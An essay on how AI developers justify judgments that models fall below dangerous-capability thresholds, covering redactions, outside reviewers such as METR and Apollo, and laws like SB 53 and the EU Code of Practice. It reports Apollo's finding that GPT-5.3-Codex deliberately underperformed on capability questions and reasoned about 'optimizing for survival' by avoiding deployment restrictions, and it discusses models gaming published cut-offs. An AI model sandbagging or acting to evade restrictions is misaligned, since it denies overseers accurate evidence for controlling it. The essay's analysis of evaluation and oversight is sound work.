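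Cotra also argues that doubling the rate of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if automation speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find, which brings it close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. She says the estimate is rough, but if it is anywhere near right, being below this threshold is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company just below it has already automated a great deal of its research.

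### Anthropic on new biological weapons

Anthropic has been candid about its doubts on biology. Its higher weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below this threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

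This definition had changed too. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the current wording, a model must be able to replace the expert, not just provide significant help. This may describe the danger better, but it also means that a model can give well-resourced attackers the help Anthropic described and remain below the threshold.

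Anthropic reported a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model judged novelty poorly. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but he asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", nearly the same complaint Stein-Perlman made in June 2025. The low feasibility scores may have decided the judgment, but readers can't tell whether a score of 5 would have reversed it or whether the time saved counts at all.

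### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), for a coding model, explains the judgment about the model's hacking ability much better than OpenAI did for its models in mid-2025. OpenAI studied severely harmful past cyberattacks and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill. A model that fails any of the tests is below the High threshold, but passing all of them doesn't prove that a model is High, because the tests leave out active defenders and the clutter of a real network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for High models.

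OpenAI also explained how it counted successes. On its simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so a model can't look weak just because it declined to answer. These details address several of the elicitation problems critics had raised.

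However, the text of the card doesn't give the cut-offs for the three hacking tests. This matters for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged to be below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. Readers needed to know whether this small difference was why only GPT-5.3-Codex needed High safeguards, or whether OpenAI had other evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was inconsistent.

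OpenAI explained its judgment on AI research much more briefly. A High rating there means the model has the ability of a "performant mid-career research engineer", and OpenAI wrote that it could rule this out based on the results of two tests. In the first, the model had to reproduce changes to OpenAI's own code. In the second, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The text gives no cut-off for either test and mostly compares the model with earlier ones. The model roughly matched them on the first test and scored slightly lower on the second. This comparison supports OpenAI's judgment only if OpenAI had good reasons to clear the earlier models. OpenAI also scored the second test on a single attempt per problem, a stricter scoring method than it used for the simulated networks.

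The public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a third ability, long-range autonomy, which means pursuing a goal over a long period without human help. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with High hacking ability, and accused OpenAI of releasing this model without them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked it. The release therefore depended on a judgment that the model was below the threshold for long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had not published such a threshold.

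In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". This is compatible with its reply, since autonomy can improve and still be insufficient. But it shows why OpenAI needed to explain how much autonomy would have been sufficient.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, taking the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. Apollo's tasks were short and told the model to commit sabotage, so they provide little evidence about long-range autonomy. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, which is more worrying for anyone relying on low scores. In some cases the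 model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

### From High to Critical

The next dispute was about Critical, OpenAI's top risk level. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking. After OpenAI models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, critics asked why OpenAI had not given the models involved a Critical rating, and OpenAI did not give Fortune a direct answer.

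A breach doesn't by itself show that a model is Critical. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for much more than a single successful attack, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI could have said which part of the definition the models failed to meet. It disclosed more about Astra. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical, and it later gave the model that rating and published its evidence. Publishing evidence was easier for Astra because one convincing demonstration can show that a model has an ability. For the models in the breach, OpenAI would have had to explain why a real attack was not enough to make them Critical.

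### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's best-known disclosure dispute was partly about timing. It opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. Critics called the card late and sparse. Google had said the release was experimental and it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The experimental label matters little for a dangerous capability, because people could already use the model. Google DeepMind has argued in detail that Gemini could not do severe harm by scheming, but it published far less of its reasoning about biology.

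xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card in August. Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, describes tests for help with chemical and biological weapons but gives no results from them. A reader of that card can't begin to assess Meta's reasoning, since the scores are missing too.

Two organisations grade developers using disclosures like these. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The criteria include risk assessment, information sharing, safety frameworks, governance, current harms and plans for controlling much more capable AI. In the July 2025 edition, one of the institute's reviewers complained that companies usually fail to explain how a given test relates to the risk.

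SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. These overall scores reveal little about how a developer explains any one judgment, as Meta's place above DeepMind shows. A developer can earn points for its written policy while publishing almost nothing about how it applied that policy to a model.

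## Reasons for withholding, and checks by outsiders and the law

Developers argue that some of their evidence is unsafe or too valuable to publish, and they are often right, but they seldom defend secrecy about the reasoning itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the clearest short statement of the case for withholding evidence. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive".

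### The case for saying less

The most serious reason for withholding is the information hazard, the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. A good biology test contains tasks that resemble real steps towards a weapon, so a full report on it would show an attacker which steps the model handles well and which still need a human expert. A full account of elicitation would also show how to get dangerous help out of a model. A developer that publishes too little can add more later, but nobody can take such details back once they are public.

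Trade secrets matter most for AI research. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company removed material that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is commercial, but it is also about safety for anyone who thinks AI progress is already too fast. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other labs how to go faster.

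Other parties control some of the information a developer might publish. Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the nuclear-risk tests that the US National Nuclear Security Administration runs on its models, and the agency gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Contracts with test makers and customers can also forbid disclosure.

Publication can also spoil a test. Once the questions are online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher even if they are no more capable. A published cut-off gives a developer under commercial pressure a score to stay below, and a model whose training data mentions the cut-off might stay below it too. The risk from models is more plausible now that Apollo Research has found GPT-5.3-Codex deliberately underperforming to avoid restrictions.

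Legal exposure is another reason to withhold an explanation. If a developer writes that a score of 60% would have changed its judgment and later releases a model that scores 61%, a plaintiff could use that statement against it. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, has further reason to let lawyers shorten its explanations.

### Which reasons cover which items

These reasons apply to some parts of a justification much better than to others. The table leaves out legal exposure, which applies to almost any candid statement. The last row of the table is the rule of inference, which sets out what results would lead to each judgment and why.

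| Item | Information hazard | Trade secret | Secrecy owed to others | Spoiled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | rarely | for AI research | sometimes | no |
| Cut-off | rarely | for AI research | sometimes | partly |
| Human baseline | no | rarely | sometimes | no |
| Elicitation method | yes | yes | sometimes | no |
| Task content | yes | sometimes | often | yes |
| Step at which the model fails | yes | rarely | often | no |
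| Rule of inference | no | rarely | rarely | partly |

A reason for withholding usually applies to the details of an item rather than the whole item. For example, a developer can disclose how many attempts the model got and whether testers removed its refusals without publishing the prompts. It can also state that the model failed at least one essential step without naming the step.

Developers have a weaker case for withholding the rule of inference. A rule such as "Undergraduates score 60% on this test, and the test is easier than helping in a laboratory" is no use to someone building a weapon. The worry about spoiled tests has some force here, but a developer can publish the rule with the results after testing. It could also give the rule to an outside reviewer beforehand to prove that it didn't move the cut-off afterwards. Developers already have to replace their tests as models reach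 the top scores, so an old cut-off soon stops being useful to a model that might deliberately score below it.

Classified work is a partial exception. If an agency won't explain its judgment to the developer, the developer can't explain it to anyone else, but it can still say that it is relying on the agency.

Avoiding legal exposure is the reason for withholding that best fits the rule of inference, but it protects the company and not the public. To limit that exposure, developers who are forced to explain themselves may use vague language that nobody can hold them to. Critics can reduce this risk by asking only for indicative results, as Reed and colleagues do.

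AI research is the difficult case because the result itself may be the secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That sentence would greatly help someone judge whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, while giving a competitor almost nothing it couldn't get from the public version. Although protecting trade secrets is a good reason to redact the measurements, it is a poor reason to leave out the company's doubt about its own verdict.

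### Redaction with outside review

The usual compromise is to publish a redacted document and let outsiders read the rest. Anthropic has the most detailed rules for this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of four grounds for redacting a Risk Report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification, which it warns will often be "very high-level". It also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version omits too much.

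An external review becomes mandatory only when two conditions hold together:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
2. The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

Under the first condition, Anthropic does not have to let outsiders review its judgment that all its models are below the threshold, however heavily it redacts the report. A wrong judgment would therefore remove the duty to have it checked. Anthropic's leadership also decides whether the second condition holds. GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund similarly complain that Anthropic decides what to redact, judges its own progress and faces independent review only under narrow conditions. The Long-Term Benefit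 Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report.

Anthropic has gone further than its rule requires by inviting METR to review several reports. When the full procedure applies, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. They must have no financial interest in the company. They also assess the redactions, including whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report. METR (2026) had already applied similar criteria to the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted original.

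Sharing secrets with reviewers creates more places from which they can leak. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key in 2026 that METR used to access public models, and attackers later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably cite such incidents as a reason to limit what it shares with reviewers, but they don't justify withholding anything harmless enough to publish.

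### What METR's review found

METR, an outside reviewer of the February 2026 Risk Report, agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it agreed largely because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and months of people using the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

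Most of its objections concern the survey of 16 staff on which Anthropic's judgment mainly rested. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, so their answers would do little to rule out that the model could replace such a researcher.

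Five respondents at first gave a different answer. Anthropic then contacted these five, but not the others, to clarify what they had meant. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers can bias a result. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

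METR also faulted Anthropic's inference that a model unable to fully automate AI research poses little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI could run all the experiments and do all the engineering while humans still chose the direction, and that this alone might speed up progress enormously.

Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR privately. The wording of a staff survey probably would not help a terrorist or a competitor, but readers needed it to see how weak the evidence was. This is one case, but it suggests that developers also withhold information without a good reason.

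The review was slow. Anthropic provided the supporting material on March 6, and METR published the review on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The review has two versions, and METR advises people to read the original.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review altogether. It had the same power over a lighter review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic redacted nothing in either case. OpenAI reviewed METR's earlier report on GPT-5 before publication, and METR removed material from it, including details of a checklist of assurances and some long extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of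 METR said that this did not affect the conclusions. He thought such a review by the company was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

An unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, and METR has said it wants companies to have only a right to redact. It now has such terms at Anthropic, which in October 2026 gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't block their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

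Deeper access for outside reviewers has come with more redaction. For its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. It could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

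That openness about the gaps helps, but it can't replace the evidence. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores showed progress speeding up by a factor of about 1.9, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment of about two therefore relied partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

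Four companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside testers need far more than access to a finished model shortly before release. It gives three reasons: a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

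Apollo got part of this from OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports with their methods, conclusions and limitations. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential.

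OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Goodfire and Transluce, though Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he likes the choice of evaluators and is glad that OpenAI did this without being forced.

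For below-threshold judgments, the evaluators' assigned topics are a bigger limitation than their access. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. The evaluators will examine whether models try to subvert their overseers and whether monitors would notice. None of the published assignments is to check whether a model is below High or Critical. At Anthropic, in contrast, METR openly questioned such a judgment when it reviewed the August report.

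### What the law requires

Companies made their first joint promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they had chosen them, and assess whether a model had crossed them or was close. They also promised to be transparent with the public about how they did this, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the commitments, they should share the more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The companies did not specifically promise to publish the reasoning behind each assessment, and nobody can enforce the commitments.

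California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They send summaries of the risks from using models internally only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

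SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to explain why its results put a model below a threshold. A short summary with a verdict may be enough to comply. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption protects an honest developer that turns out to be wrong and weakens the argument that explaining a judgment is legally risky.

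Developers may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law enforces a developer's own framework. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce the more generous promises the company makes elsewhere about Risk Reports.

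In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, which would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with similar frameworks, summaries and grounds for redaction. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

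The European Union comes closest to what Stein-Perlman asked for, but developers give the full justification to officials, not the public. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification of why the risks from a model are acceptable, including the safety margins. They must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This requirement is nearly the same as the falsification criterion, which no report met when Reed and colleagues checked in 2025.

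The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate the risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine those safeguards. But a developer that has written the full justification for the AI Office can no longer say that publishing it would be much extra work, since it would only have to take out the hazardous details.

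The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, relies on auditors instead. Anthropic says it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of how it keeps the same commitments. By mid-October Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and a pledge to work with an auditor doesn't commit a company to publishing its reasoning, so how much the public learns will depend on what the companies let their auditors publish.
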